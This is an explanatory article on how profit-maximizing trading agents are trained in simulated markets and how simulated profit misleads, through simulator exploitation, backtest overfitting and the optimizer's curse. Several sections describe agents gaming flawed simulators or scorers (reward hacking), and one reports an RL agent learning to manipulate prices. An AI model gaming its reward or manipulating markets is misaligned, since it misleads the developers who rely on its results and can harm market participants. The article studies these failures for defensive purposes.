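# Simulator exploitation and backtest overfitting by profit-maximizing trading agents

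## How trading agents are trained and tested on simulated markets

A trading agent is a computer program that decides when to buy and sell shares, currencies or other assets, and how much. Its developers usually train and test it on a simulated market before letting it trade with real money. The simulator calculates which of the agent's orders go through, at what price and with what profit. Because the simulator only approximates a real market, an agent that maximizes profit can make simulated money from the simulator's errors, which is called simulator exploitation. Backtest overfitting is a different failure, in which a strategy fits chance patterns in one period of past prices and loses its profit in any other period.

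### The order book and a small trade

An exchange keeps a limit order book for each asset, an electronic list of unfilled offers to buy and sell it. *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example. The highest price any buyer offers (the best bid) is $585.33, for 18 shares. The lowest price any seller will take (the best ask) is $585.94, for 200 shares, and another 200 are for sale at $585.98. The 61-cent gap between the best bid and the best ask is the spread, and the price halfway between them is the mid price.

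A trader who wants ten shares immediately sends a market order, which takes the best price available, and pays $5,859.40. Selling them a moment later, before prices have moved, brings in $5,853.30, so the round trip costs $6.10. If the broker also charges a commission of one basis point (one hundredth of one percent) on each trade, that adds about $1.17, for a total of roughly 12 basis points of the money invested. Anyone who trades in and out like this every day has to foresee price movements at least that large, on average, to break even.

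Larger orders cost more per share. A market order for 300 shares would buy all 200 offered at $585.94 and the other 100 at $585.98. *Understanding Order Types* (2026), an investor bulletin by staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), warns of this with an example in which half of a 1,000-share order executes at $3.00 and half at a higher price. A large purchase also leaves fewer shares for sale in the order book, and other traders may raise their prices in response. The price movement that an order causes is called its market impact.

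A trader who is willing to wait can instead place a limit order, which sets the worst price the trader will accept. A limit order to buy at $585.50 would join the book as the new best bid and save 44 cents a share compared with the market order, but only if someone agrees to sell at that price, which may not happen. Exchanges generally rank waiting orders by price and then by time of arrival, so a simulator needs a rule for deciding when a waiting order is filled, or executed.

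### Profit as a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent receives a description of its situation (the state) and chooses an action, then receives a number (the reward) and a new state. Training adjusts the policy, the rule that turns states into actions, to increase the total reward over time. In their survey *Reinforcement Learning for Quantitative Trading*, Sun, Wang and An (2021) credit Moody and Wu with the first attempt to trade this way. They sort the later work into four tasks: trading a single asset, dividing money among many assets, carrying out a large order at the least cost, and market making, which means quoting prices to buyers and sellers at once and profiting from the difference (the spread).

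Wang, Holzer and colleagues (2025), in *FinRL Contests*, describe a typical design from open competitions they ran from 2023 to 2025. The agent trades the 30 stocks of the Dow Jones index. Its state is a list of 181 numbers: the cash balance and, for each stock, the price, the number of shares the agent holds and four technical indicators, which summarize recent price movements. Its action is a list of 30 numbers, which are the shares of each stock to buy or sell. It cannot sell shares it does not hold. The reward is the change in the account's total value. Other designs differ mainly in the actions. *Reinforcement Learning in Financial Decision Making* (2025), a systematic review, contrasts agents that choose only whether to buy, sell or hold with agents that choose order size and timing from a continuous range.

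In Wang and colleagues' worked example, the agent has $100,000 in cash and ten shares at $200. It buys five more, and the price rises to $201. The agent now has $99,000 in cash and fifteen shares worth $3,015, so the account has grown from $102,000 to $102,015 and the reward is 15. Ten of those dollars came from shares the agent already had and five from the purchase, which carried no transaction fee. The contest simulators charge 0.1% of every purchase or sale. At that rate, buying the five shares would cost $1 and selling them about another $1, for a total of about two fifths of the $5 gain.

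One common training method, the policy gradient, runs the current policy through the simulator many times and adds up the rewards of each run into a return:

R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The method then changes the policy to make actions from runs with a return above some baseline more likely. Because the method evaluates each run only by R, a dollar that the simulator paid out by mistake reinforces the actions that led to it as strongly as a dollar earned from a good forecast.

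Rewarding raw profit also encourages reckless bets that happen to succeed, so many designers account for risk in the reward. Moody and Wu optimized a form of the Sharpe ratio, a measure of profit relative to its variability. In one design from the 2025 FinRL contest, a language model reads news about each stock and scores its risk from 1 to 5, and a high score for the whole portfolio lowers the reward.

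### Language models as traders

In that contest design, the language model only supplies inputs to a numerical policy, a neural network that turns numbers into orders. Since about 2022, researchers have also built agents in which the language model itself does the trading. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 185 studies from this field and its background, using a search that ran to the end of September 2026. The agents it describes take in news, prices and sometimes charts, store past decisions and outcomes, reason in text, and issue an order. FinAgent, for instance, uses both text and images to choose stock trades directly.

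Other language-model agents search for strategies that a conventional program can trade. AlphaAgent proposes a hypothesis about what predicts returns, writes it as code, and refines it using test results. Such a system can optimize for simulated profit without reinforcement learning. If it keeps only the versions that do best in a backtest, which calculates what a strategy would have earned on past data, this selection pushes its strategies toward higher simulated profit, as the policy gradient does for a numerical policy.

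### Replay, cost formulas and markets that respond

In principle, either kind of agent could learn on a live exchange, but Sun and colleagues call this "risky and impractical". An untrained policy acts more or less at random and would pay the spread on every mistake, and a live market supplies only one day of experience per day. A simulator on a graphics processor is much faster. Wang and colleagues ran 2,048 copies of their stock market in parallel on one such chip and got about 227,000 simulated steps a second. At one step per trading day, that is some 900 years of trading every second. But the data covered only 2020 and 2021, so the copies were repeating the same two years about 450 times a second, which gave the agent more practice but no new market history.

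Their simulator is a form of market replay, which Balch and colleagues described in 2019 as by far the most common way to evaluate a strategy. The program reveals recorded prices one step at a time and carries out the agent's orders at the current price. The simplest replays take this to be the mid price or the last trade price, at which the agent might not have been able to trade. Better ones make the agent buy at the ask and sell at the bid, and the most detailed ones replay the whole order book.

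*Mixture-of-Experts for Cryptocurrency Order Execution* (Ardaiz, Budati and Habibnia, 2026) used a detailed simulation. Its agents had to sell 20 units within 50 minutes, in ten steps, into recorded bitcoin order books from the Binance exchange. A large sale fetches a lower price because it uses up the best bids and moves on to worse ones. But the next order book comes straight from the recording, whatever the agent has just done. The ten best bid levels in the median book totaled 20.9 units, so an agent could use up most of the visible demand at one step and find it restored at the next.

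Simulators usually account for trading costs by keeping the recorded prices and subtracting a charge. The FinRL contests charge 0.1%, which is meant to cover commission and slippage, the difference between the price a trader expects and the price the trader gets. The percentage is the same for five shares as for five million, though an order for five million would empty most order books many times over. More careful formulas estimate market impact and raise the percentage for larger orders. Of the 80 trading systems in the survey by Xia and colleagues that produced actual trades and tested them, only 47 reported any explicit trading costs.

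A reactive simulator replaces recorded market data with simulated traders. Many researchers use ABIDES, an open-source program in which software traders send orders to a simulated exchange. One configuration in *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) places the learning agent among 100 noise traders, who buy or sell at random; 10 value traders, who have a forecast of the price; 10 momentum traders, who act when a short moving average of prices crosses a longer one; and 50 investors, who deal only with the market makers. The learning agent's trades change the order book that the other traders respond to.

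Balch and colleagues compared the two approaches by placing a large order in each. In the replay, they bought twice the number of shares available at the best ask, and repeated this at 100 different moments of a recorded morning. On average, the mid price jumped and then drifted back towards its recorded path, because the recorded orders kept arriving unchanged. In the reactive market, they bought every share on offer within 1% of the best price, and the price settled at a new level. They ran each of these simulations twice with the same random numbers, once with the order and once without, to isolate the order's effect.

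The second result agrees better with existing models of market impact, but the experiments used different order sizes and clocks, and the artificial traders were very simple. Balch and colleagues did not choose between the two results, and a real market could not easily settle the question because nobody can rerun the same morning without the order. They did warn that a policy trained on replay may learn to exploit price patterns that would vanish if the market could respond.

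Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi (2026), in *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation*, illustrate how much simulated profit can depend on the market's response to a strategy's own trades. Their simulator has no individual traders. It draws each order from probabilities they estimated from US stock data, and every trade changes the probabilities of later orders. When they turned this effect off, one test strategy earned more as they raised its position limit. With the effect on, profit levelled off or fell beyond a certain size. They write that a simulator that ignores the effect of its user's trades "overstates profits and understates risk".

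A reactive simulator is still not safe, because an agent may learn to profit from behavior that only the artificial traders show. Vyetrenko, Byrd and colleagues (2019), in *Get Real*, compared simulated markets with real ones on a long list of statistics and found significant discrepancies. Researchers mostly write the artificial traders' rules by hand and can rarely check those rules, because public data do not show who placed which order.

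### The Sharpe ratio

Total profit is a poor basis for comparing strategies, since anyone can raise it by taking larger risks. The standard measure is the Sharpe ratio. The CFA Institute's *Sharpe Ratio and the Information Ratio* defines the version for past results as the average return minus the risk-free rate (what safe government debt would have paid), divided by the standard deviation of the returns.

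A strategy that returns 18%, −2%, 8%, 18% and −2% in five successive years has an average return of 8% and a standard deviation of 10%. With a risk-free rate of 3%, its Sharpe ratio is (8 − 3) / 10 = 0.5. A steadier strategy with the same average return and a standard deviation of 5% would have a ratio of 1.0.

Because the ratio is estimated from a sample, it has a sampling error. If returns are independent and normally distributed, its standard error is roughly √((1 + S²/2) / T), where S is the ratio and T the number of periods. For the five years above, the standard error is 0.47, almost as large as the ratio itself, so the record is barely distinguishable from that of a strategy with no merit. Analysts often convert a monthly ratio to a yearly one by multiplying it by √12, assuming that over a year the average return grows twelvefold and the standard deviation only by √12. Lo (2002), in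 *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, showed that this conversion is not valid in general. It can fail, for example, when one month's return is correlated with the next.

A faulty simulator can produce a high Sharpe ratio. If it overpays the agent slightly on every trade, the average return rises with very little added variation, so the ratio goes up.

### Testing in time order

Machine-learning researchers divide their data into three parts. The agent learns from the training data, its developers use the validation data to compare versions and adjust settings, and they reserve the held-out data for a final test. A random division often works for pictures or sentences, but market data must stay in time order, with the oldest part used for training and the newest for the test. Otherwise, the agent would train on prices from later dates than those it is tested on.

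For some FinRL tasks, the organizers withheld roughly the latest 15% of the data and encrypted the dates. For others, they collected new prices after entrants had submitted their models. Ardaiz and colleagues trained on 9 to 14 January 2023, tested on 16 to 20 January, and left 15 January unused to prevent leakage between the two periods.

A single split tests a strategy on only one period, and by the end of that period the training data may be badly out of date. Walk-forward testing repeats the split as time advances. Wang and colleagues describe a daily version, and for a stock-trading baseline they use 30 days for training and 5 for validation. The agent trains on days 1 to 30, and its developers use days 31 to 35 to adjust its settings. They then retrain it on all 35 days and let it trade on day 36, after which the whole window moves forward a day. In this version the agent trades at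 live prices with imaginary money, so each test can happen only once. With historical data, a developer who dislikes the result can change the strategy and test it again on the same "held-out" period.

Training results also depend on luck. Ardaiz and colleagues trained their standard agent 100 times on the same data, changing only the random starting point. In 11 of the runs, the agent learned to do nothing and left its whole holding for the forced sale at the end of each of the 500 test episodes. If a study reports only one training run, that run could be one like these or an unusually good one.

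At a minimum, a trading agent must be tested on data from a later period than the data it was trained on, but much of the published work does not show that this was done. Xia and colleagues examined 80 language-model systems and found that 50 reported a time-consistent split. For the other 30, readers cannot tell whether the agent earned its profit on data it had already learned from.

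## Two errors that make simulated profit misleading

Simulated profit can be too high because the simulator is wrong, or because the test happened to cover a period that suited the strategy. For a policy π tested on a history h, the simulated profit S splits into three parts:

S(π, h) = R(π) + E(π) + L(π, h)

R is real profit, the average amount the policy would earn in the real market over many periods like the one in the test. E is simulator error, the average amount by which the simulator overstates R over those periods. L is luck, the remainder. Luck depends on the particular history and averages to zero for a policy chosen in advance. Simulator error depends on the policy but not on the history. For example, a simulator without trading fees overstates profit far more for a policy that trades every minute than for one that buys once and waits.

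Simulator exploitation occurs when training or selection favors a policy because its E is high, and backtest overfitting occurs when the cause is a high L. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) borrows the idea of overfitting from machine learning, where it means that a model "targets particular observations rather than a general structure". One of the paper's examples is a rule that holds a stock whenever its average price over the last m days is above its average over the last n days. A researcher can try every pair of m and n on the same price record and keep the most profitable pair, but part of that pair's profit will come from chance patterns in the record.

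Even R does not measure skill, since an agent that holds shares in a rising market earns real money. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested language-model agents in 91 runs over three periods of the US stock market. In the median run, exposure to the market and to common investment styles accounted for 78% of the return. Wang also measured luck that comes from the agent rather than the history. When one model traded the same period twice with different random seeds, its final returns differed by 5.2 percentage points on average, while the best and worst models of the 2026 period were only 8.7 points apart. A developer can average out this luck by repeating the run, but not luck with the history, which is the same in every repeat.

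### Telling the errors apart

Suppose a developer tests three policies for a year. The honest policy would really earn 5%, and the simulator values it correctly. The exploiting policy would really lose 3%, but the simulator overstates its profit by 20 points. Leaving out trading costs could cause an error of about that size if the policy buys and sells the whole account 167 times in the year, at the 12 basis points per round trip worked out earlier. The overfitted policy would really earn nothing, and the simulator makes no error in valuing it, but the test year happened to suit it.

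| Policy | Real profit | Simulator error | Luck | First backtest | New data, same simulator | Same data, better simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | +5% | 0 | 0 | +5% | +5% | +5% |
| Exploiting | −3% | +20 | 0 | +17% | +17% | −3% |
| Overfitted | 0% | 0 | +12 | +12% | 0% | +12% |

A developer who chooses the policy with the highest backtest result gets the exploiting one and loses 3% instead of earning 5%. Testing on new data in the same simulator would expose only the overfitted policy, while testing on the same data in a better simulator would expose only the exploiting one. Statistical tests for overfitting check only whether a result is due to luck, so a strategy deliberately given future prices can pass them.

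A real test is less clear than the table, which assumes that luck has no effect in the new period. If the overfitted policy's yearly returns have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, one new year of results is barely enough to distinguish a true average return of 12% from one of zero. The market may also have changed. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets*, cite evidence that trading on known predictors of stock returns earned less after the period covered by the original research, and less still after publication. Overfitting would cause a decline like that, but so would other investors trading on the same predictors. A more accurate simulator also helps only if it corrects the error the policy exploits. For example, more accurate fees will not expose a policy that profits from impossible fills.

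### Whether a profit maximizer will find the errors

The argument that a trading agent will learn to exploit its simulator has four premises: the simulator credits some behavior with too much profit, the agent's exploration can reach that behavior, the excess profit is distinguishable from noise, and nothing penalizes the behavior. If all four hold, training reinforces the behavior.

Almost every simulator makes some behavior more profitable than it would be in reality. Zhu and Cai give examples from reinforcement learning, such as trading at a price that was not available in real time, or trading so often that the orders would have moved a real market. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a simulator as exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from reality, as with the honest and exploiting policies above. It proves that if an agent can freely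 adjust the probability of each action, every imperfect simulator is exploitable, unless it ranks all policies just as reality does or one of the two values them all equally. The proof uses small changes to a policy. If some change raises simulated profit and lowers real profit, the policies before and after it form such a pair. If no such change exists, the two rankings must be the same. The result holds even among nearly optimal policies, though the proof covers only finite sets of states and actions.

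However, a reversed pair may cost very little money. The same paper derives a limit on the damage, which depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose rewards are between 0 and 1 per step and the simulator's probabilities for the next state are off by at most 0.001 in total. With a discount factor of 0.9, one policy cannot beat another by more than about 0.09 in the simulator and also lose to it by more than about 0.09 in reality, out of a maximum return of 10. With a discount factor of 0.99, the limit is about 9 out of 100. The worst case grows from roughly 1% to 9% of the maximum because small errors accumulate over a longer horizon.

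An inflated score does not always change what the agent learns. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that adding the same constant to every score leaves the ranking intact. A trading simulator that omits a fixed monthly data fee therefore overstates profit but still identifies the best policy. In the example above, the bad policy beats the honest one only if the error exceeds 8 points. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), a study of policy-gradient training, finds that smaller errors can still slow learning, because the policy may stall near the behavior with the inflated score before moving towards the better one.

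Whether exploration reaches the behavior depends partly on the available actions and the number of attempts. An agent that trades once a day cannot profit from an error in how the simulator fills orders within the day. If an untrained policy finds a profitable error in one run out of 1,000, the chance of seeing it at least once is about 10% in 100 runs and 99% in 5,000. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), on language models trained with automatically checked answers, cites work that separates how easily a model discovers a scoring bias from how strongly it then exploits it. Likewise, a simulator error could be hard for a trading agent to find, yet exploiting it could dominate the policy soon after the first few successes.

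Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, show that an agent can learn to manipulate prices from very little information. In their simulated market, purchases permanently raise the price and sales permanently lower it, but this effect grows much more slowly than the size of the order. Twenty small purchases therefore raise the price far more than one sale of the same total lowers it. The agent had to begin and end each run of 21 steps with no shares, and its state contained only the step number, its holding and the price. At first it bought and sold with no clear pattern, but within 500 runs it had learned to buy for 20 steps and sell everything in the last. Tsaknaki and colleagues study this as manipulation that might work in real markets. But if a simulator's impact formula is wrong, the same kind of training can produce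 a strategy that profits only in the simulator.

Success is not guaranteed, though. Of the 100 bitcoin-selling agents described earlier, 11 learned to do nothing at all.

Noise can hide even a large opportunity. When Tsaknaki and colleagues set their market's volatility from Microsoft's share price, no method earned a statistically significant profit over 1,000 test runs, not even a strategy computed with full knowledge of the formula. The agent succeeded only when they cut the volatility to less than a fifth of that level. Errors that recur on every trade are easier to find. Suppose the simulator overpays each trade by 5 basis points and the profit on a trade has a standard deviation of 1%. The average overpayment reaches two standard errors after 1,600 trades, which takes more than six years at one trade a day but 16 days at a hundred a day.

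This reasoning assumes that the noise differs from run to run. A replay of one fixed history repeats the same noise, so a lucky sequence of trades earns the same profit every time the agent repeats it. The agent can then learn this noise as well as the simulator's flaws, and training can produce a single policy that both exploits the simulator and overfits the backtest.

Developers have the most control over whether anything penalizes the behavior that the simulator rewards too much. They can charge for trades, limit turnover or make costs rise with order size. *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments* (2026) reports that the last of these changed the course of training, rather than only reducing the final profit. A penalty can also introduce a new error. Zhu and Cai warn that a policy rewarded for its estimated Sharpe ratio can exploit the way volatility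 is estimated.

Together, the premises support a strong tendency, not a certainty. They are most likely to hold for an agent that trades often, trains for a long time and pays too little per trade.

### The optimizer's curse

Selection inflates results even if the simulator is perfect. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if each estimate is right on average. The highest estimate is likely to be one that is too high.

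Their simplest case has three options whose true values are all zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is 0.85. The same calculation applies to three worthless trading strategies, each tested on one year of returns. According to Bailey and colleagues, the estimated Sharpe ratio of such a strategy has a standard deviation of about 1 around a true value of zero. The best of the three will have an estimated ratio of about 0.85 on average, but its expected ratio in the following year is zero.

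Real differences between the options reduce the effect. If the true values are 1 apart, the chance of picking the best option is 73% and the expected disappointment is 0.54. If they are 3 apart, the figures are 98% and 0.07. These numbers come from Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007). The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of an error in its simulation.

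None of this requires intent. A developer who keeps the best of the three strategies will be disappointed on average, even if all three are fixed rules written years ago. Wahi makes the same point about language models, arguing that an optimizer can concentrate on a scorer's weakness without representing it, just by keeping high-scoring outputs. Similarly, a developer who picks the policy with the highest simulated profit will tend to pick one whose profit the simulator overstates, even without knowing which policies those are. Smith and Winkler assumed estimates that are right on average. A simulator that leaves out costs overstates profit even before selection, which makes the disappointment larger.

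Smith and Winkler propose using Bayesian statistics to adjust each estimate towards what was plausible beforehand. Suppose the true Sharpe ratios of a family of strategies are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the error in a one-year test has a standard deviation of 1. The best estimate of a strategy's true ratio is then a fifth of its measured ratio, so a backtested ratio of 1.5 becomes 0.3. The adjustment is only as accurate as its assumptions, and this one doesn't account for simulator error.

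Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019) applied the same idea to robotics simulators in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*. They trained controllers for two balancing machines in simulators with randomly varied physical properties, such as mass and friction. They showed that the best average score over a sample of these simulators overstates, in expectation, the best average score achievable over all of them. A larger sample reduces this bias. Varying the simulator turns part of its systematic error into luck, which averages out. A trading developer could vary fees and fill rules in the same way, but any error common to every version would remain.

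### The same policy in a small account and a large fund

If a policy is trained in a simulator that ignores market impact, whether its simulated profit is sound depends on how much money it will manage. Wang's benchmark estimates impact as a stock's daily volatility multiplied by the square root of the order's share of average daily volume. For a stock with a daily volatility of 2% and $500 million of trading a day, an order for $10,000 would cost about 0.9 basis points in impact, and an order for $100 million would cost about 89 basis points.

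Suppose the policy puts the whole account into this stock and its forecasts earn 30 basis points per round trip before impact. The $10,000 account pays about 2 basis points for buying and selling and keeps 28. The $100 million fund pays about 179 and loses 149. The code, price data and simulated percentage return are the same for both. The simulator is accurate enough for the small account, where most of the simulated profit is real. All of the fund's simulated profit is simulator error, and it would still appear however much new data was tested in the same simulator.

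The error E therefore depends on both the policy and its size, so a developer has to fix the size before judging whether a simulator is good enough. Zhu and Cai note that costs set for one representative account can be wrong for an account of another size. The error can also be negative. They cite records of institutional trades in which some investment styles cost less than several pessimistic estimates. A developer who relied on a simulator built on those estimates would reject profitable policies.

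### A language model that remembers past prices

Profit that comes from a language model's memory is harder to classify. A model whose training data run to late 2023 may have learned how share prices moved in 2021 and 2022. If a developer designs an agent on 2021 data and holds back 2022 for the final test, the profit may well persist in that test because the model's training data cover both years. But it will shrink on data from 2024, as it would after overfitting.

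By the definitions above, this is a simulator error. The simulated trader of 2022 acts on information that no trader had in 2022. The same advantage recurs in any earlier period the developer chooses, and disappears only when the test period starts after the model's training data end. The test that separates the two errors therefore needs data that are new to the model, not just to the developer. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (2026) concludes that dated training and test periods do not establish what information an agent could use.

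Wang tested for this memory by asking GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. The rank correlation between its answers and the actual movements was 0.69, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. For periods after the model's training cutoff, the correlation was 0.25, with a margin of error that included zero.

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Profit Mirage*, looked for the effect in trading results. They ran five published agents on GPT-4o, whose training data end in October 2023, over six months of 2021 and six months of 2024. The market rose 13% to 14% in both periods, but the agents' Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower in 2024. Luck could account for part of the fall, because the test covered only one period before the training cutoff and one after.

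The other half of the test is to correct for the model's recall on the old data. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, describes a method that subtracts what a prompt makes the model recall, which cut inflated returns by up to 67%. But the survey also covers an experiment in which hiding company names improved returns within the training period, because distraction from the model's general knowledge of the companies lowered returns more than its knowledge of later events raised them.

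## Trades that cost too little and do not move prices

If a simulator undercharges for trading, it overstates the profit on every trade, and the error adds up the more an agent trades. Suppose an agent's forecasts earn 1 basis point per round trip, and it buys and sells with its whole account once a day. Over 250 trading days, a simulator without trading costs shows a profit of about 2.5%. If each round trip actually costs 12 basis points, as in the earlier ten-share example, the account loses about 24%.

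A flat percentage fee stops the agent from trading on forecasts worth less than the fee. But once a forecast is worth more than the fee, simulated profit grows in proportion to order size, so the best order is the largest one that the agent's cash or position limit allows.

### How cost grows with order size

The impact estimate in Wang's benchmark, described earlier, is a version of the square-root law, which researchers have observed in studies of large orders. Abbade and Costa, in *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments*, give its general form as

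impact = Y × σ × √(Q / V)

Here Q is the size of the order, V is the average daily volume, σ is the daily volatility of the price, and Y is a constant, typically between 0.5 and 1. An order four times as large moves the price twice as far. The law is an average over orders executed at different speeds. Bonart (2026), in *Diffusive Market Impact*, describes impact as proportional to size below a certain low trading rate. The square-root law therefore overstates the impact of very slow trading.

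Most practitioners use a different description, according to Guéant (2013), in *Permanent market impact can be nonlinear*. It comes from Robert Almgren and Neil Chriss, who separated the price movement that lasts after a trade from the movement that disappears. The version that Abbade and Costa use has three parts. Per dollar traded, an order of x shares costs

½ασ(x/V) + ε + βσ(x/V)

The first part is permanent impact. The order shifts the price by ασ(x/V), and the trader pays half of that on average because the shift builds up while the order fills. The second part, ε, is half the spread, set here at 5 basis points. The third is temporary impact, the extra cost of using up the best offers before new ones arrive. In this formula, the cost per dollar rises linearly with order size rather than with its square root.

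Whether a trade makes money can depend on the cost formula. Suppose a forecast is worth 20 basis points before costs, and Y × σ is 2%, or 200 basis points. For simplicity, this example charges the full impact on the whole order and ignores the spread and commission. If q is the order's share of daily volume, the trade earns 20 − 200√q basis points. The table compares this with the trade's earnings under a flat fee of 10 basis points, for a stock with $500 million of trading a day.

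| Order, share of daily volume | Order in dollars | Profit with flat fee | Profit with square-root impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | $1.25 million | +10 points, $1,250 | +10 points, $1,250 |
| 0.44% | $2.2 million | +10 points, $2,200 | +6.7 points, $1,500 |
| 1% | $5 million | +10 points, $5,000 | 0 |
| 4% | $20 million | +10 points, $20,000 | −20 points, −$40,000 |

With the flat fee, every trade size is profitable and the largest earns the most. With square-root impact, profit in dollars is highest at about 0.44% of daily volume, where 20 = 300√q. At 4%, the trade loses 20 basis points, but the flat-fee simulator shows a gain of 10. Below 0.25%, the flat fee is too high, and an agent trained with it would skip some profitable small trades.

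Charging the full impact on the whole order overstates the cost, because the first shares trade before the price has moved far. If impact grows with the square root of the quantity filled, the average cost per share is two thirds of the final impact. The most profitable order size is then 1% of daily volume, and the 4% order loses about 7 basis points instead of 20.

The Almgren-Chriss formula, with a volatility of 2% and both coefficients set to 1 for illustration, puts the cost of the 4% order at 17 basis points, which leaves a profit of 3. The same trade therefore gains 10, gains 3 or loses 20 basis points, depending on which of three common cost models the developer chose.

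### An experiment with two cost models

Abbade and Costa tested whether the cost model changes what agents learn. They used five standard reinforcement-learning algorithms (A2C, PPO, DDPG, SAC and TD3) to trade NASDAQ 100 stocks on daily data from 2010 onwards. The agents traded in three environments. In the first they bought and sold individual stocks, in the second they could also borrow money and bet on falling prices (margin trading), and in the third they chose what fraction of the portfolio to hold in each stock. One set of agents paid a flat 10 basis points per trade and the other paid Almgren-Chriss costs.

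In the stock-trading and portfolio environments, every algorithm was trained once with default settings and once with settings that an automatic search chose using data up to January 2025. The margin environment used only four algorithms and no tuning. The final test covered 2025, when an index fund holding equal amounts of the same companies returned 19%.

The largest change in behavior came from TD3 with default settings in the stock-trading environment. With the flat fee, it traded 19% of its portfolio every day and paid about $200,000 a day in costs. With Almgren-Chriss costs, it traded 1% a day and paid about $8,000. Its average order fell from 1% of a stock's daily volume to 0.2%. Turnover fell 19-fold and costs fell 25-fold, so nearly all of the saving came from trading less. The agent's return fell only from 22% to 18%, and its Sharpe ratio rose from 0.8 to 0.9 because its returns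 varied less.

The effect on returns was much less consistent:

| Environment | Algorithm | 2025 return, flat fee | 2025 return, Almgren-Chriss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock trading, tuned | PPO | 34% | 25% |
| Stock trading, tuned | TD3 | 24% | 30% |
| Portfolio, tuned | A2C | about 30% | about 30% |
| Portfolio, tuned | PPO | 31% | 28% |
| Portfolio, tuned | DDPG | 28% | 27% |
| Portfolio, tuned | SAC | 30% | 29% |
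| Portfolio, tuned | TD3 | 26% | 32% |
| Margin, untuned | A2C | 5.5% | 6.4% |
| Margin, untuned | PPO | 15% | 9% |

In the portfolio environment, the five algorithms averaged about 29% with either cost model, but TD3 moved from last place to first when the cost model changed. In the margin environment, DDPG's Sharpe ratio rose from −2.1 to 0.3 and SAC's fell from −0.5 to −1.2.

These returns are hard to compare because the cost model affects each one in both training and scoring. Abbade and Costa report 20 backtests for each of the first and third environments. Five algorithms, two cost models and two sets of settings make 20 combinations, so they apparently scored each policy only with the costs it had trained on. PPO's fall from 34% to 25% could mean that it learned a worse policy, or that the 34% left out costs that the 25% included. Running the flat-fee policy through the Almgren-Chriss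 simulator as well would have separated these explanations, because the difference between its two scores would have measured how much of its profit came from the flat fee.

Lower reported costs can mislead for the same reason. With a half-spread of 5 basis points, the Almgren-Chriss formula charges small orders less than the flat fee of 10 basis points. In the portfolio environment, the tuned TD3 agent had higher turnover under Almgren-Chriss costs than under the flat fee (1.77% against 1.51%), yet its trading costs were about 15% lower. Turnover is the safer comparison because it measures how much the agent traded, regardless of how the simulator priced those trades.

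With twenty backtests, each combination also had only one training run. Identically trained agents can behave very differently, as the bitcoin-selling experiment showed, so a six-point difference in one test year could easily come from the random starting point. The fall in TD3's turnover from 19% to 1% is so large that it is harder to dismiss, but it also comes from a single pair of runs.

Even the agents that paid for impact traded more as training went on. Under Almgren-Chriss costs, the untuned PPO stock-trading agent's average order grew from 1% to 2.4% of daily volume, and its turnover from 2.2% to 7.9%. Tuning kept both much lower, but they still more than doubled. One possible reason is overfitting. With each pass through the same price history, the agent predicts that history better, which inflates its expected gain from a trade and so justifies a larger order despite the impact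 cost. In the portfolio environment, PPO's test results peaked after ten passes and then worsened.

### Simulated markets that respond

The price in a replay returns to its recorded path after a trade, so *Optimal Execution with Reinforcement Learning in a Multi-Agent Market Simulator* (Hafsi and Vittori, 2024) trained an agent in ABIDES instead. The agent had to buy 20,000 shares within 30 minutes in a market with 1,000 noise traders, 102 value traders, 12 momentum traders, and market makers that updated their quotes every second.

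The agent bought at almost exactly the starting price on average, although a large buyer should normally push up the price it pays. Buying equal amounts at regular intervals cost more. When Hafsi and Vittori raised the number of noise traders to 2,000, the agent paid less than the starting price on average, while buying at regular intervals still cost more. The agent may have timed its purchases well, but the patterns it used came from artificial traders with fixed rules. Hafsi and Vittori varied the number of noise and momentum traders but not their rules, so their tests cannot show whether the advantage would survive against traders with different rules.

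*Reinforcement Learning in Queue-Reactive Models* (Espana, Hafsi and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market without modelling individual traders. Orders arrive at random at each price, at a rate that depends on how many orders are already waiting there. The rates come from an earlier study of France Télécom shares between 2010 and 2012. If a trader buys everything at the best ask, the mid price rises by about 0.8 ticks on average, a tick being the smallest possible price step. The next event in the order book lowers the price by about 0.1 ticks on average, and it tends to fall further afterwards. If the trader buys only half of what is on offer, the price drifts upwards.

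The agent had ten minutes to buy 25 units, and every 25 seconds it could buy all, half or none of the units offered at the best ask. Its average cost was about 1.0 tick per unit, compared with 1.4 for the best simple rule. Most of that advantage came from information about waiting orders. An agent whose inputs were only the time, the number of units left to buy and the ask price did worse than the schedule of equal purchases. Its results improved when Espana and colleagues added the number of units waiting at the best ask to its inputs, and again when they added the number at the best bid.

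These quantities also drive prices in the simulator. Real traders react to news, other markets and their own positions, so waiting orders should predict prices less reliably in real markets than in the simulator. Espana and colleagues tested the policy across a range of settings for how the price moves when a queue empties, and it beat the best simple rule in all of them, by up to 27%. But every setting assumed a market in which only waiting orders matter.

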